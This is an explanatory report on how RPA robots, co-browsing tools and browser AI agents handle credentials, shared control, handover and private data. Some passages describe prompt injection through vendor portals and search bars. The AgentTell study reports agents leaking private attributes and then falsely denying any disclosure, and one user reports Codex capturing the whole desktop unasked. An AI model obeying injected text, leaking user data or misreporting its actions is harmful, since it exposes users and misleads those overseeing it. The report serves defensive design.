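The scoring table in GSA's playbook, which covers AI systems as well as robots, gives far more weight to what a program can read than to whether a person is supervising it. Suppose an agent files expense claims unattended and without review. It handles personal data, uses both the internal network and the internet, and has a standard account. It scores 100, which is in the "critical" band. With a person present and reviewing before it acts, it scores 85, which is still "high". If the company instead left it unattended but kept personal data away from it, it would score 50, or "moderate". The points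 are GSA's judgment, not measurements of harm.

### Where current agents get their access

Browser agents get their rights in several ways, and each keeps some of the older rules and drops others.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Older rule it keeps | Older rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own browser profile | Every site where she is signed in | The program can do nothing its user cannot | Access only to what the task needs |
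| A separate remote browser where she signs in for the task | The sites she signs in to there | Both of these, if she signs in sparingly | None by design, but she may sign in to too much |
| A shared agent on each user's own credentials | Whatever that user can reach on the agent's machine | The program can do nothing its user cannot | Access only to what the task needs, unless someone restricts the account |
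| A shared agent on its maker's credentials | Whatever the maker can reach on that machine | The user never sees the password | The program can do nothing its user cannot |

The user's own profile is the most convenient choice. A website recognises a signed-in browser by a cookie, a small file the site stored there when she logged in. An agent working in that browser needs no password, and she has already completed the multifactor check. This avoids nearly all the trouble and expense of a robot account, which is probably much of its appeal. A vault adds no protection here, because the agent starts out already logged in. A simple improvement is to create a second browser profile, sign in to the expenses site there, and let the agent use only that profile.

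A remote browser is closer to the unattended robot's separate machine, because it runs on another computer and starts without the user's sessions or files. Microsoft offers one for computer use, a tool in Copilot Studio that lets an agent operate a Windows computer or a website. According to a Microsoft notice republished by itelio, this hosted browser entered preview in September 2025. It is on by default, and administrators can turn it off. Microsoft also sells pools of cloud computers for its agents. This isolation protects everything the user has not signed in to there, but once the agent signs in to her mail, an injected instruction can reach it.

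Microsoft's documentation for the preview version of Copilot Studio describes several of these choices in detail, and the information below comes from it. According to *Computer-Use Agents Hit GA* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied, the tool became generally available on 13 May 2026, so some defaults may have changed.

An agent built with the preview version runs on its maker's credentials by default. Microsoft considers this suitable for agents that work on their own, like unattended robots. But makers can also share agents with colleagues, and Microsoft warns that anyone using a shared agent with this setting can act with the maker's access on the agent's machine.

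UiPath's rule is meant to prevent this situation, which takes even less effort to exploit. Suppose a finance manager builds an agent that looks up the status of expense reports and shares it with the sales team. A salesperson could ask it to approve his report. Even if the manager told the agent only to look things up, the model may not follow that instruction, and the login would still permit the approval. She could prevent this by giving the agent an account that can read reports but not approve them. She could also choose the setting that uses each person's own credentials, though every user would then need a login to the machine.

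Copilot Studio keeps the older practice of storing passwords in a vault. The maker saves a username and password for a particular site or program, and the tool enters them when that site's sign-in prompt appears. Microsoft says it encrypts the credentials and never exposes them to the model, so an injected instruction should not be able to make the model reveal the password. Tying each password to a web address should also help against fake login pages elsewhere. Neither measure protects the session after login, and the employee in the expense example never saw the finance password either.

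People may also give passwords away themselves. Microsoft's agents can email a human reviewer to request missing information, and Microsoft cautions that the agents may request information they should not have. It tells reviewers not to reply with passwords or card numbers, partly because the system may store the replies in logs that other staff can read.

Microsoft promotes reusing saved credentials across several agents as a convenience. GSA's rules allow sharing between automations that need the same ordinary permissions, but normally forbid it for accounts with elevated permissions. The same limit would make sense for agents. If five agents share a login that can change supplier records, a prompt injection that reaches any one of them can alter those records.

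### Limiting which sites the agent can use

An allowlist specifies the sites and programs that a robot or agent may use, with everything else off limits. GSA already uses allowlists for its unattended robots, whose developers must file a request for each website the robot needs. The list is mostly a second safeguard for a scripted robot, since the script already determines where it goes, but it may be the only control on where an agent goes.

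By default, the preview version of Microsoft's tool could work on any site or program, and makers had to turn on the list of allowed sites and programs. The list stopped the model from acting on other sites but not from opening them. In Microsoft's example, the list contains only microsoft.com and the Edge browser. The model can still open Bing from Edge's search bar, but its clicks there fail.

This leaves two gaps. If the tool sends the model a picture of each page it opens, any instructions on that page reach the model, whether or not it can click there. Opening a page can also leak information, because whatever the model types into the search bar goes to the search engine. An injected instruction to search for a customer's account number would leak it without any click on a forbidden site. Microsoft also recommends setting browser policies that limit the machine to trusted sites, which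 should close both gaps better than the tool's list.

Even a strict allowlist limits which sites an agent can use, not what text it reads there. Many trusted sites contain text written by outsiders, such as supplier messages, customer reviews or comments on expense reports. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent signs in to a vendor's portal every night and then updates the company's accounting and inventory software. The allowlist has to include all three. If the vendor, or someone who has broken into the vendor's account, puts an instruction in the portal, the agent may follow it when updating the company's records, even though it uses only allowed sites.

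The expense example suggests dividing the nightly job between two logins. An agent could read the portal with an account that cannot change anything, and pass on a few fields such as order number, quantity and price. A scripted robot with its own account could then check each field against the original order and enter it. A false price within the robot's limits could still get through, but an instruction hidden in the portal could not make the robot do anything other than enter those fields. Microsoft suggests a similar mix for a different reason, with ordinary robots doing the steps that stay the same and agents handling the screens that change.

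## Sharing the mouse, keyboard and screen

Even with a restricted login, an attended robot shares a computer with its user. Windows normally gives them one pointer and sends whatever either types to the active window. A robot often moves the pointer to a button and then sends a click. If the user moves the mouse in between, the click lands somewhere else. If she opens a chat message while the robot is typing an amount, the last digits may end up in the chat.

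UiPath's *Robot User Guide* says that people often cannot use the computer during such a run because they might disrupt the robot. Even checking on the robot can cause errors. In *Disable human action*, a thread on UiPath's forum, Lucky0906 describes running robots on company servers and connecting by remote desktop to see whether they were working. Switching to the robot's window often meant moving the mouse, which made the robot miss the button it was meant to click.

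### Blocking the user's input

The crudest remedy is to disable the user's input. In UiPath, a developer puts the sensitive steps inside a block, and the computer ignores the mouse, the keyboard or both while those steps run. Lucky0906 tried this and reported no further trouble.

The developer also chooses a key combination that restores the user's input. UiPath included it so that developers would not lock themselves out while testing. It works even if other keys are pressed, in case the robot hangs while sending keystrokes. But once someone uses it, the robot cannot block input again during that run, which leaves the remaining steps unprotected.

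An employee who doesn't know the combination can't use the quickest way to stop the robot, and being able to stop it is much of the reason she is there. HelpSystems' *Input*, the documentation for another automation product, describes a safer design. The block on user input ends when the task does, and anyone can end it sooner with Ctrl+Alt+Del, which a worried user might well try without being told.

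Blocking also has gaps. Some touchpad gestures and touchscreen actions reach Windows as software events, just as the robot's own clicks do, so UiPath cannot block them. Blocking fails too when a robot without administrator rights runs a job started by the orchestrator while a program with higher rights is in front. UiPath's workaround is to give the robot administrator rights, which seems a bad trade for most office work because it makes the robot's account far more powerful to protect the run from stray clicks.

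Blocking user input can also fail on remote desktops. In *Block User Input activity is not working on Amazon workspace*, \_nithish describes a robot on a desktop rented from Amazon, which people reached from their own machines. Users could still click in the robot's windows despite the block. The only reply suggested a fix for jobs that the orchestrator starts. For robots that people start by hand, it suggested telling them what not to do while the robot runs.

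### Sending input without the pointer

A robot can click a button without moving the user's pointer. UiPath offers two ways to do this, as alternatives to the real pointer movements and key presses it calls "hardware events". With "Windows Messages", the robot sends a program the same kind of message that Windows would send it after a click. With "Simulate", the robot triggers the button through the program's own technology.

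UiPath's *Technology Comparison* warns that these two methods may not work in every program. For example, a form that offers suggestions after each keystroke may not react if the whole text arrives at once. The methods also do not stop the user from closing the window or moving to another page. They make a run harder to follow, because a watcher sees fields fill up but no moving pointer.

### A separate session for the robot

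UiPath's picture-in-picture feature, discussed in hacky's forum thread and now called a robot session, is a more thorough solution. The robot works in a small window that stays on top of the user's other windows, according to UiPath's *Robot session (previously Picture-in-Picture)*.

The robot session comes in two versions. One opens a second Windows session on the same machine, as if another person had logged in. The other stays in the user's session and gives the robot a virtual desktop with its own set of windows.

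| | Second Windows session | Virtual desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware events | Work | Do not work |
| Finding buttons by their image | Works | Does not work |
| Recording the run or taking screenshots | Works | Does not work |
| Windows Home and Windows Server | Not supported | Supported |
| Starting a run | Slower | Faster |

UiPath recommends the virtual desktop over the second Windows session when both would work, because it starts faster and uses fewer resources. In *PIP Mode Automation not working with Desktop application*, a developer chose the virtual desktop so the user could do other things while the automation ran. It failed with a desktop program and with remote desktop, and another forum member advised switching to the second session.

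That version needs a Windows username and password, so people who normally log in with a PIN have to enter them separately. In *Run PiP mode without having to manually enter login credentials*, a user who did log in with a password still got repeated login failures. Start-up programs open a second time, and nobody can restart the computer until the session is closed. UiPath's *PiP known issues and limitations* also lists a shared clipboard. If the employee copies a sentence from an email just after the robot copies an invoice number, the robot could paste that sentence into the invoice field.

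The small window also limits what a supervisor can see. With a virtual desktop and two monitors, the preview covers only the main monitor. A window that opens on the other monitor appears as a black area, and the robot keeps working in it. To see properly or correct something, the user clicks "Join", and the robot's session fills her screen until she clicks "Leave".

Once a user joins the robot's session, the two compete again for one set of controls. The tutorial *How to use UiPath's Block User Input Activity Example* therefore demonstrates blocking user input inside the robot's window as well. Separate sessions prevent accidental collisions, but the user and the robot still need a way to take turns when the user wants to intervene.

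### How co-browsing divides control

Co-browsing avoids part of the problem because the customer and the representative each have their own pointer. The IBM system that Aoki described passes on a field's name and its new value, so two people can work in different parts of a form. They interfere with each other only if both edit the same field or one of them leaves the page.

The usual arrangement also puts the customer in charge. Zoho's *Privacy by design in Cobrowse experiences*, a marketing page, describes a typical version. Once the customer has joined, the representative can only look at the site and draw on it. To scroll, type or move to another page, the representative must request control, which the customer can refuse. If she agrees, she keeps the use of her own mouse and keyboard and can end the session at any time.

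Google Cloud's *Use Screen Share*, written for contact centres, describes three modes of access. Every session starts as view-only. Remote control needs a further request and lets the representative act in the customer's active tab. "Full device" mode needs another request and lets the representative see whichever tab or screen the customer opens. Switching to this mode automatically turns off remote control, so the representative never has the widest view and control at the same time. Either side can end the session after confirming.

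Some products have weaker safeguards. The default mode at 8x8 gives the representative full control. Remote-support tools can go further and lock out the person at the computer. ISL Online's *Tips to protect remote work from interruptions* (2026) explains how a technician can block that person's mouse and keyboard. If the technician connects directly to a computer set up for unattended access, the block takes effect without further confirmation. That makes sense for repairing a computer in an empty office at night, but it would be alarming in a customer's browser.

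Browser agents could also ask for control separately from permission to view. Zoho counts scrolling and following links as control, so a view-only agent under the same rule could only comment on pages that the user opens. That may be enough for someone who wants help understanding a tax form. For most errands, it would be more useful to let the agent move around a site and have it ask before changing anything. A product would have to work out site by site which actions count as changes.

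The customer's right to keep using her own mouse during co-browsing is harder to carry over to browser agents. A representative can see the customer start typing, or hear her say "let me do that", and wait. An agent chooses its next click from a screenshot that may be several seconds old. If the user has scrolled in the meantime, the agent may click whatever has moved to where the button was. A person and an agent therefore probably need to take explicit turns.

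### Steps that wait for the user

Nearly two decades ago, IBM researchers built CoScripter, a tool with explicit turns. This Firefox add-on recorded what someone did on a website and played it back. It stored each action as a line of near-English, such as an instruction to click the Search button (Leshed, Haber and colleagues, 2008, *CoScripter*). People shared these scripts on an internal wiki that any of them could edit.

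CoScripter scripts could leave some steps to the user, such as entering a password. The word "you" marked these steps, so "you choose a hotel" paused the script until the user had chosen one. Users could also run a script one step at a time, which made it easier to see what the program was about to do.

This readability let people without programming skills check a script. In *the social scripting continuum*, Udell (2007) printed a script that updated a Facebook status. It went to the site, entered an email address and password, clicked "Login", and went to the profile page. In the original version, the fourth step was to click "Password" instead of "Login". Anyone reading the list could have noticed the mistake, though Udell doesn't report who did.

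Stepping through a script also taught people the task. One manager ran a reporting script step by step at least 28 times over five months, and stopped because he had memorized the steps. Staff at KAS Bank, by contrast, lost track of processes after robots took them over. Someone who has gone through every step with the program should be better at taking over when it gets stuck, although the IBM team did not test this.

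Taking turns went less smoothly for some users. After CoScripter had been in use at a large company for more than ten months, 601 employees had tried it and 54 were using it regularly. The researchers emailed those who had stopped, and 23 of them gave a reason related to the tool. Ten described reliability problems, and three had trouble coordinating scripts that alternated between their own steps and CoScripter's. Three is a small number, but Leshed and colleagues don't report how many of the 23 had used such a script.

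In separate interviews with eight people, most of them regular users, one request was for a script to restart automatically after the user had done her part. This suggests people had to restart it themselves. To restart automatically, the program has to work out when the user has finished, and a filled-in password field doesn't mean she has also ticked the box beneath it.

CoScripter also had trouble when a page differed from the one its script assumed. One script included an instruction to click a "Health" link. On a page without that link, CoScripter clicked a random one, because it interpreted instructions loosely. Another user's script stopped when it could not find a text box. That user was better off, since he at least knew something was wrong.

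### One handover, from pause to restart

A complete handover has five stages. Suppose a robot is filing an expense claim and the site requires the names of the guests at a client dinner, which only the employee knows.

1. **Pause.** The robot finishes its current action and stops sending input. If it has blocked her mouse and keyboard, it has to release them.
2. **Signal.** A message tells her what the robot needs and where to enter it. If she is at lunch, the message has to reach her some other way, because the site may sign her out before she gets back.
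3. **Person acts.** She types the guests' names.
4. **Return.** She clicks "Continue". This is safer than having the robot resume when the mouse has been still for a few seconds, since she may only be looking up a surname.
5. **Check.** The robot compares the screen with the one its next step requires.

Developers can easily leave out the last stage, because a run will usually work without it. But if the employee also fills in the amount and clicks "Save", the site stores the dinner and opens a blank form for the next expense. The script's next step is still to type 84.50 into the amount field. The blank form has a field with the same name and attributes, so the selector finds a match, and the robot enters the dinner a second time.

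If she had closed the tab by mistake, the selector would have found nothing and the robot would have stopped with an error, which is annoying but harmless. The blank form is worse because the screen is wrong but still fits the script, so the robot does not stop. The robot tracks only its place in a list of steps, and the employee's extra work did not advance it.

A developer can add checks. Before typing, the robot could read the expense number at the top of the form, see whether the amount is already filled in, and ask the employee if anything is different. But the developer has to predict how people will change the screen, which is hard because people trying to help often do things the developer didn't expect.

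A browser agent does this last check more or less automatically, because it captures the page again before each action. After the employee saved the dinner expense, the agent would see a blank form and, if the page lists them, the expenses already saved, and would probably go on to the taxi fare. This is an advantage over scripts, and it makes takeover much more practical.

An agent can still misread what the user did. Suppose she takes over and deletes a hotel charge because the stay was private. The agent was told to claim everything from the Lisbon trip, so it may see that the hotel is missing and add it again, since the page shows what changed but not why. Products could prevent this by asking her for a short note at the handover, such as "I removed the hotel on purpose".

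The advantage also shrinks if the agent looks at the page less often. Developers can let OpenAI's models operate a computer by returning individual mouse and keyboard actions, or by writing code that performs several actions, with loops and conditions, in a single call. OpenAI recommends code for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. While that code is running, the agent is much like a scripted robot. A user who takes the mouse halfway through could produce the same duplicate expense, so a takeover should begin only after the code has finished or been cancelled.

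### Takeover in a remote browser

Current products handle takeover quite differently, partly depending on whether the agent works in a remote browser or on the user's own computer.

Nova Act, an agent service from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, has a feature called "UI takeover". According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* (2026), when the agent reaches a task that needs a person, it passes control of a remote browser to an operator, who watches a live video stream and uses a mouse and keyboard. AWS suggests this for logins and for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. It treats yes-or-no approvals separately, since they need only a screenshot.

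The developer decides where in the workflow a person can take over. AWS provides the software, but the customer must set it up and run it. The software can alert supervisors by Slack or email. AWS advises developers to set time limits that suit the situation, perhaps allowing longer for a login than for a CAPTCHA, and to plan for requests that nobody answers. This arrangement is similar to how companies run unattended robots, with someone on call rather than at the desk. It is less helpful when a supervisor notices a mistake at a point the developer did not foresee.

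OpenAI's approach has changed several times. Its earlier product, ChatGPT agent, paused when a site required a login and asked the user to take control of its virtual browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, it took no screenshots while the user was in control, to protect their password. The agent then tried to resume where it had stopped, but sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the user a second time.

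OpenAI has since withdrawn that product. Its replacement has a "cloud browser", which runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes her own. At first, the cloud browser could not sign in to websites. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task stopped if it reached a login page and might stop at a CAPTCHA.

The current version brings takeover back, with a separate form for passwords. OpenAI says that ChatGPT pauses at a supported sign-in page and shows the user a secure form. Her username and password go straight to the remote browser without the model seeing them, and the task continues in the signed-in session. If ChatGPT gets stuck for another reason, it asks her to take over on her phone or computer. She can also ask for control and get a link to the browser.

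The form hides a password better than a takeover does, because the user does not have to steer the browser. But OpenAI's promise covers only what she types into the form, and the company's page on the current product does not repeat its older assurance about screenshots during a takeover. A cautious user should therefore assume that the model may see whatever she does during a takeover.

MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a reviewer's experience with the feature. On a Mac, the cloud browser sometimes prompted the reviewer to take over, but the interface was frozen or the login panel never appeared. On an iPhone, a takeover to solve a CAPTCHA worked after several attempts, and the agent then collected the data. The sign-in also carried over to the Mac. This was one person's test soon after launch, but it shows how a handover can fail in the signal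 and return stages, however capable the agent is.

### Takeover on the user's own computer

When an agent works on the user's own machine, the two again compete for the mouse. In *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, Vaughan (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex app takes over the whole active desktop on Windows, so the user can't do other work on that machine until the task ends. She can watch and steer the agent from her phone or another computer.

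On a Mac, the same app can work in the background. MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature* describes agents that use their own cursors to operate several programs without bringing them to the front. This achieves much of what a robot session does without a second login. The user can stop the task or take over at any time. The user and the agent can still interfere with each other in a shared program, so OpenAI suggests that users who want to keep using their browser ask Codex to use a different one.

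Codex also has a mode for working while the Mac is locked. It unlocks the computer briefly and covers every display so that nobody nearby can read the screen. According to OpenAI's documentation, if it detects any keyboard or pointer input at the computer, it locks the Mac again and won't unlock it until the user has done so herself. Unlike UiPath's block, which ignores the person's mouse input, this safeguard stops the work. That would be a sensible default for other agents too, because a touch on the mouse often means that someone has seen a problem, though an accidental nudge would also stop the work.

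*Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, from Claude's maker Anthropic, describes a preview feature for Macs that lets Claude operate most desktop programs but only view browsers, for which Anthropic has a separate tool. Only one Claude session can control the computer at a time, and the user can easily stop it. While Claude has control, the software hides programs the user has not approved and keeps the window with Claude's own messages out of its screenshots.

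A notification tells the user to press Esc to stop. The key works from anywhere, ends the current action at once, and brings back her hidden programs. Unlike UiPath's combination, the key is the same on every run, and she doesn't need to learn it beforehand. Anthropic also keeps the key press from reaching the program on screen, so that a prompt injection can't use it to dismiss a warning.

This stops the agent but is not a full handover, as Anthropic describes no button for giving control back. To continue, the user would presumably type a new instruction, which is slower than clicking "Continue" but gives her a natural chance to mention the hotel charge she has just deleted.

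## Getting consent and hiding private data in a shared session

A representative who can see a customer's page can read everything on it, including her address, her account balance and the card number she is typing. Co-browsing products limit this by getting the customer's agreement before the session starts and by hiding parts of the page from the representative.

### Opening a session

Suppose a customer phones a shop because its checkout page keeps rejecting her order. According to Zoom's *Add features*, a session built with its kit opens like this:

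1. She clicks a help button on the shop's website, which gives her a six-digit code.
2. She reads the code to the representative over the phone.
3. The representative enters it on the shop's support page, and the software connects the two browsers.
4. Either of them can end the session with a button.

The software uses the code to identify which of the many browsers open on the site belongs to the caller. 8x8's *Co-browsing* describes the same steps for phone calls. In a web chat, the representative gets an invitation automatically because the chat already connects the representative to the customer.

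Other products let the representative start the session. Genesys' *Setting up your website for co-browse sessions* describes a version in which the customer then sees a request for permission. Exotel's *Cobrowse Options* describes a pop-up that lets the customer allow or decline, and an optional code that the representative gives the customer to type in.

If the customer's browser generates the code on the shop's own site, a stranger who talks her into revealing it still needs access to the shop's support page to use it. Zoho allows only members of the organization to start a session, and once one representative has used its key, no one else can. If the helper issues the code, the customer has to trust that the helper is genuine.

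Companies can leave some of these protections off. Exotel's pop-up is optional, and Zoom turns off both remote assistance and the customer's approval of it by default. A shop that turns on only remote assistance would let representatives scroll a customer's page without asking her again. The representative may also change after she agrees to a session. Exotel lets a representative invite colleagues or hand the session to one of them, and its documentation mentions the colleague's acceptance but not the customer's.

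A co-browsing session normally covers only the sites where the company has installed the software. In 8x8's product, a session continues on another domain, such as a sister company's site, only if co-browsing runs there too. *What Is Enterprise Co-Browsing?*, a guide by the vendor Cobrowse, describes limiting sessions to approved domains or particular pages. Exotel instead offers a list of blocked addresses, which someone has to keep up to date.

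A Zoom session also ends automatically if the representative waits more than three minutes for the customer to join, or if either side takes more than two minutes to reconnect. With 8x8, the customer can stop sharing and start again without a new code, for example to check her bank balance in private.

### How field masking works

Like the IBM system, Genesys' software sends changes in the page rather than pictures of it. It works from the page's HTML, the code that tags each heading, field and button. The representative's copy may therefore look slightly different. For example, a line may break in another place.

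Since the software sends the page in pieces, it can leave some out. In Genesys' product, a developer marks a field by adding `cobrowse="false"` to its tag. The card-number field at the shop's checkout might look like this:

`<input type="text" name="cardNumber" cobrowse="false">`

Suppose the customer has left out the last digit of her card number. The two sides would then have roughly the following:

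| Part of the page | What the customer sees | What the representative sees |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ana Costa | Ana Costa |
| Card number | 4111 1111 1111 111 | Asterisks or a blank |
| Delivery | Express | Express |
| Error message | "Card number is too short" | "Card number is too short" |

The representative can tell her what is wrong without ever seeing the number.

The Cobrowse guide recommends removing such data on the customer's device, before the software transmits anything. Otherwise the card number would still pass through the co-browsing company's servers, even if the representative's screen hid it, and could end up in a recording. Zoom likewise says its software does not send masked data to the representative's side.

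Masking a field is different from locking it. Genesys has a second label, `viewonly`, for fields that the representative may read but not change. In Zoom's product, masking a field also locks it, so the representative can neither see nor change its contents.

The customer can't easily check whether the company has masked a field, because her own screen looks the same either way. Exotel can show her a short message when she types in a masked field, but only if the company turns this feature on. If no message appears, the company may also have forgotten to mask the field or thought it harmless.

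### Choosing what to hide

A company can mask chosen fields and show the rest, or mask everything except chosen parts. Zoom shows all data by default, and the company using it lists what to mask. Cobrowse calls the opposite policy "Private by Default".

The policies differ most when the website changes. For example, the shop might start selling wine and add a field for the customer's date of birth. If the shop masks only chosen fields, every representative can read the new one until somebody adds it to the list. If it masks everything by default, the new field stays hidden until somebody approves it. Wrongly hidden fields are also easier to notice, because a representative who needs one will complain, but nobody is likely to complain about seeing too much.

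Cobrowse sells the stricter policy but says little about the effort it takes. Someone has to approve every part of every screen that representatives need, and until then representatives may be trying to help with a mostly blank page. This is a lot of work for a bank with hundreds of screens, though probably worth it.

As a middle course, Zoom can also mask every field that a customer can type in. But pages often repeat what people have typed. If the shop's next page says "You are paying with card 4111 1111 1111 1111", the field mask does not cover that text. Zoom has a separate setting to mask text and images, but it does not work inside a "shadow DOM", which developers use to isolate one component of a page from the rest.

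Masking also depends on mirroring the page rather than sharing the screen. Exotel says its masking does not apply to screen sharing or to anything outside form fields. Exotel's option for customers who move between domains switches to a form of screen sharing. If the shop sends its customers to a separate payment site, the mask could disappear when they reach the card-number field. Exotel notes that some payment sites block this kind of sharing, but then the protection comes from the payment site.

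And no mask prevents a customer from reading her card number aloud when the representative asks for it.

### When the customer says yes to an impostor

Consent protects a customer from a helper she doesn't want, but much less from one who has lied to her. In remote-support fraud, for example, a criminal poses as a technician and persuades the victim to grant access to her computer.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) counted 47,794 complaints about tech and customer support fraud in 2025. It puts the losses at $2.1 billion, behind only investment fraud and business email compromise. That is about 46 percent more than the $1.46 billion that Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, gives for the previous year. People aged 60 and over lost $1 billion of the 2025 total, according to Techlicious.

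These figures cover more than remote access, since some victims only pay for repairs they don't need. They also leave out a lot, because the FBI can count only what people report, as CyberScoop points out.

Microsoft (2024) described how a criminal group misused Quick Assist, a remote-help program included with Windows 11. In some cases, the group flooded a worker's inbox with subscription emails, then phoned her, posing as IT support, and offered to fix the problem. The worker entered a code from the caller, allowed screen sharing, and approved a further request for control. In several cases the group then installed ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays.

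The victim agreed three times, so nobody had to break into Quick Assist. Each time, she was asked only whether to grant access. She needed to know whether the caller worked for her company, and a code can't show that.

In 2024, Microsoft advised people to accept help through Quick Assist only if they had contacted the support staff themselves. According to Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025), Windows users must now read a warning about scams and tick a box before they grant access. Microsoft now also blocks an average of 4,415 suspicious connection attempts a day, about one in eighteen of all attempts, and ends a session if it detects signs of a scam. For help within a company, it recommends a different program, Remote Help, which works only inside the organization.

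Many of the impostors now make contact through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling program. Punto Informatico's *Truffa del falso supporto tecnico su Teams* reports that Teams has begun to show a warning by default before and during calls from suspected impersonators. TechRadar's *IT helpdesk impersonation hits Microsoft Teams once again* lists Microsoft's advice to companies, including agreeing on a phrase that real help-desk staff use to identify themselves.

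The fraud still works. In September, Microsoft's *Impersonating IT support* (Patil, Sangwa and colleagues, 2026) described another such campaign. In October, the security company Arctic Wolf documented more than 400 incidents that began with outsiders contacting employees on Teams. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers bury inboxes in spam then show up on Microsoft Teams* (2026), attackers still used Quick Assist most often and could have malicious code running within 15 minutes of the victim's reply.

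It is hard to tell from this how much the defences have helped, because nobody knows how many attacks they stopped. Microsoft doesn't say how many people turned back at the tick-box, and I expect few did. Someone with a friendly technician on the phone will probably tick a box as readily as she types in a code. Blocking a suspicious connection doesn't depend on her judgment, and neither does Arctic Wolf's main recommendation, to let only approved outside organizations contact employees on Teams (reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Exploit Teams External Chat to Breach Organizations*, 2026).

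Co-browsing is less attractive to this kind of criminal because an impostor would need access to the shop's support page, and would then see only one customer's session on one website. These limits hold even if the customer is completely deceived.

### What a browser agent receives

A user of a browser agent shares the session with a program, and usually also with the company that runs the language model. The way these agents read pages exposes a lot of sensitive information to them, according to *PrivWeb* (2025), a proposal for hiding private data from web agents.

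The masks that websites set up for co-browsing don't work on browser agents. Only the co-browsing software looks for a label such as `cobrowse="false"`, so an agent that reads the page directly from the browser also gets the data the masks are meant to hide, such as card numbers. Screenshots expose this data too, as full screen sharing does.

An agent's maker could filter the page before the model receives it, but would have to decide what to hide on websites it has never seen. Websites mark password fields in a standard way, and some also label card fields, but diagnoses and salaries have no such label. Hiding everything by default would be safest. A co-browsing representative could then ask the customer what a page says, but the model needs to read the page to choose its next step.

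Makers have therefore concentrated on login details, and they use different methods:

| Method | What the model does not receive | What it can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover in OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT agent | Screenshots taken while the user has control | The page once she hands it back |
| Secure sign-in form in ChatGPT's cloud browser | The username and password | Pages behind the login |
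| Password manager 1Password with Anthropic's Claude | Passwords and one-time codes | Pages behind the login, and which login it used |

When Claude requests a login, 1Password shows the user which one, so that she can approve it, choose another or refuse. Claude stops reading the website while 1Password fills in the details. It starts again only after 1Password reports back, when the details have been submitted and are no longer on the screen. According to Anthropic, this does not work for credit cards, so a customer at a checkout would have to enter her card number some other way.

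A signed-in page can hold far more private information than the password that opened it. ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, kept screenshots in the user's conversation until the user deleted it, and OpenAI then removed them within 90 days. A limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors could view them to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or improve its models. OpenAI did not train on business customers' data by default. For individual subscribers, OpenAI's page on these policies described the use of their data to improve models as opt-in in one place and opt-out in another.

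Zoho, by contrast, says that its co-browsing representatives can't record a session and that it keeps only timestamps and logs afterwards. Someone who gets help with her tax return in a Zoho session should therefore leave no copy of it behind, whereas ChatGPT agent would have left pictures of it in her chat history.

A user may have more than one kind of data to delete. *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* states that OpenAI's Atlas browser also keeps "browser memories", which disappear when the user deletes the linked web history.

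An agent can also capture more than anyone intended. *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents* (2026), a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes a session in which Codex's page screenshot tool timed out, so Codex captured the whole desktop without asking. The screenshot included a private browser window and went into the conversation, where the user found it by chance. This is one person's unconfirmed account, but the fault resembles Exotel's switch from mirroring to screen sharing, because in both cases the software falls back on a method that reveals more. It would be safer for an agent to stop and report that it can't see the page.

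### When the agent's clicks give the secret away

In co-browsing, hiding a field from the representative works because they have no other way to learn what is in it. But an agent that has read a secret can reveal it without writing it down.

Browsers normally stop one website's scripts from reading another's protected data, but an agent carries information between sites in its working memory, and this affects what it clicks. Suppose an agent reads on a union's website that its user is a member, then books her a conference place on a site with separate booking routes for members and non-members. If it chooses the members' route, it reveals her membership to the conference site, even though she never typed it.

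*AgentTell* (2026) tested this kind of leak. In one experiment, agents that had read a user's affiliation chose the matching route in 90.3 percent of sessions, although the user had asked them to keep it private. The pages contained no planted instructions. Leak rates varied a lot, with personal attributes and account settings among the highest and the names of services where the user had accounts the lowest.

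In 34.5 percent of the sessions with a leak, the agent falsely told the user in its final message that it had disclosed no personal or account information. Watching the run would have done little to help a supervisor notice the leak, because clicking on the members' route looks like a sensible step.

The reliable remedy is to keep the agent from reading the secret, just as masking hides private data from a representative. Using a separate browser profile that is not signed in to the union's site would do this, and would be much more reliable than asking the agent to be discreet.

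### How far one approval reaches

In co-browsing, the customer's agreement covers one conversation. She is usually present throughout, so she can object or leave if the representative opens the wrong page. Agreeing to let an agent use a website can cover much more.

By default, OpenAI's ChatGPT asks before its cloud browser visits a new website. Assodigitale's *ChatGPT Work ora accede ai siti con login tramite un modulo sicuro* (2026) names the three settings as "Always ask", "Auto approve" and "Always allow". The user's approval applies to the website, whatever the task. If she permanently allows an airline's site so that ChatGPT can check the baggage rules, ChatGPT can return next month to change a flight without asking for access, though it should ask her to confirm the change.

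The user's sign-in also outlasts the task. A Zoom co-browsing session ends within minutes if the two sides lose contact. But after a user signs in through ChatGPT's secure form, the cloud browser stays signed in to the website until the login expires, which takes weeks on some sites.

OpenAI has since extended this to "dots", assistants that keep working between chats. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), since 2 December a dot can sign in with a saved login once the user approves. It then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears its cookies. In July the cloud browser could not yet sign in anywhere, so a user who decided then that the product was safe enough was judging something quite different from what she had by December.

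At sign-in, OpenAI has a separate model check the request and the destination for signs of phishing before the secure form appears. The user can also inspect the website's address herself. The model's check is a useful counterpart to Microsoft's blocking of suspicious connections, since it may catch a fake login page that she would have accepted.

But it covers only the sign-in. In remote-support fraud, the helper is an impostor from the start. A browser agent can be genuine and working on the real website, and the user can have good reason to approve it, yet a prompt injection on a page it reads can mislead it days later. OpenAI says its protections against such hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it, according to Xcelcor.

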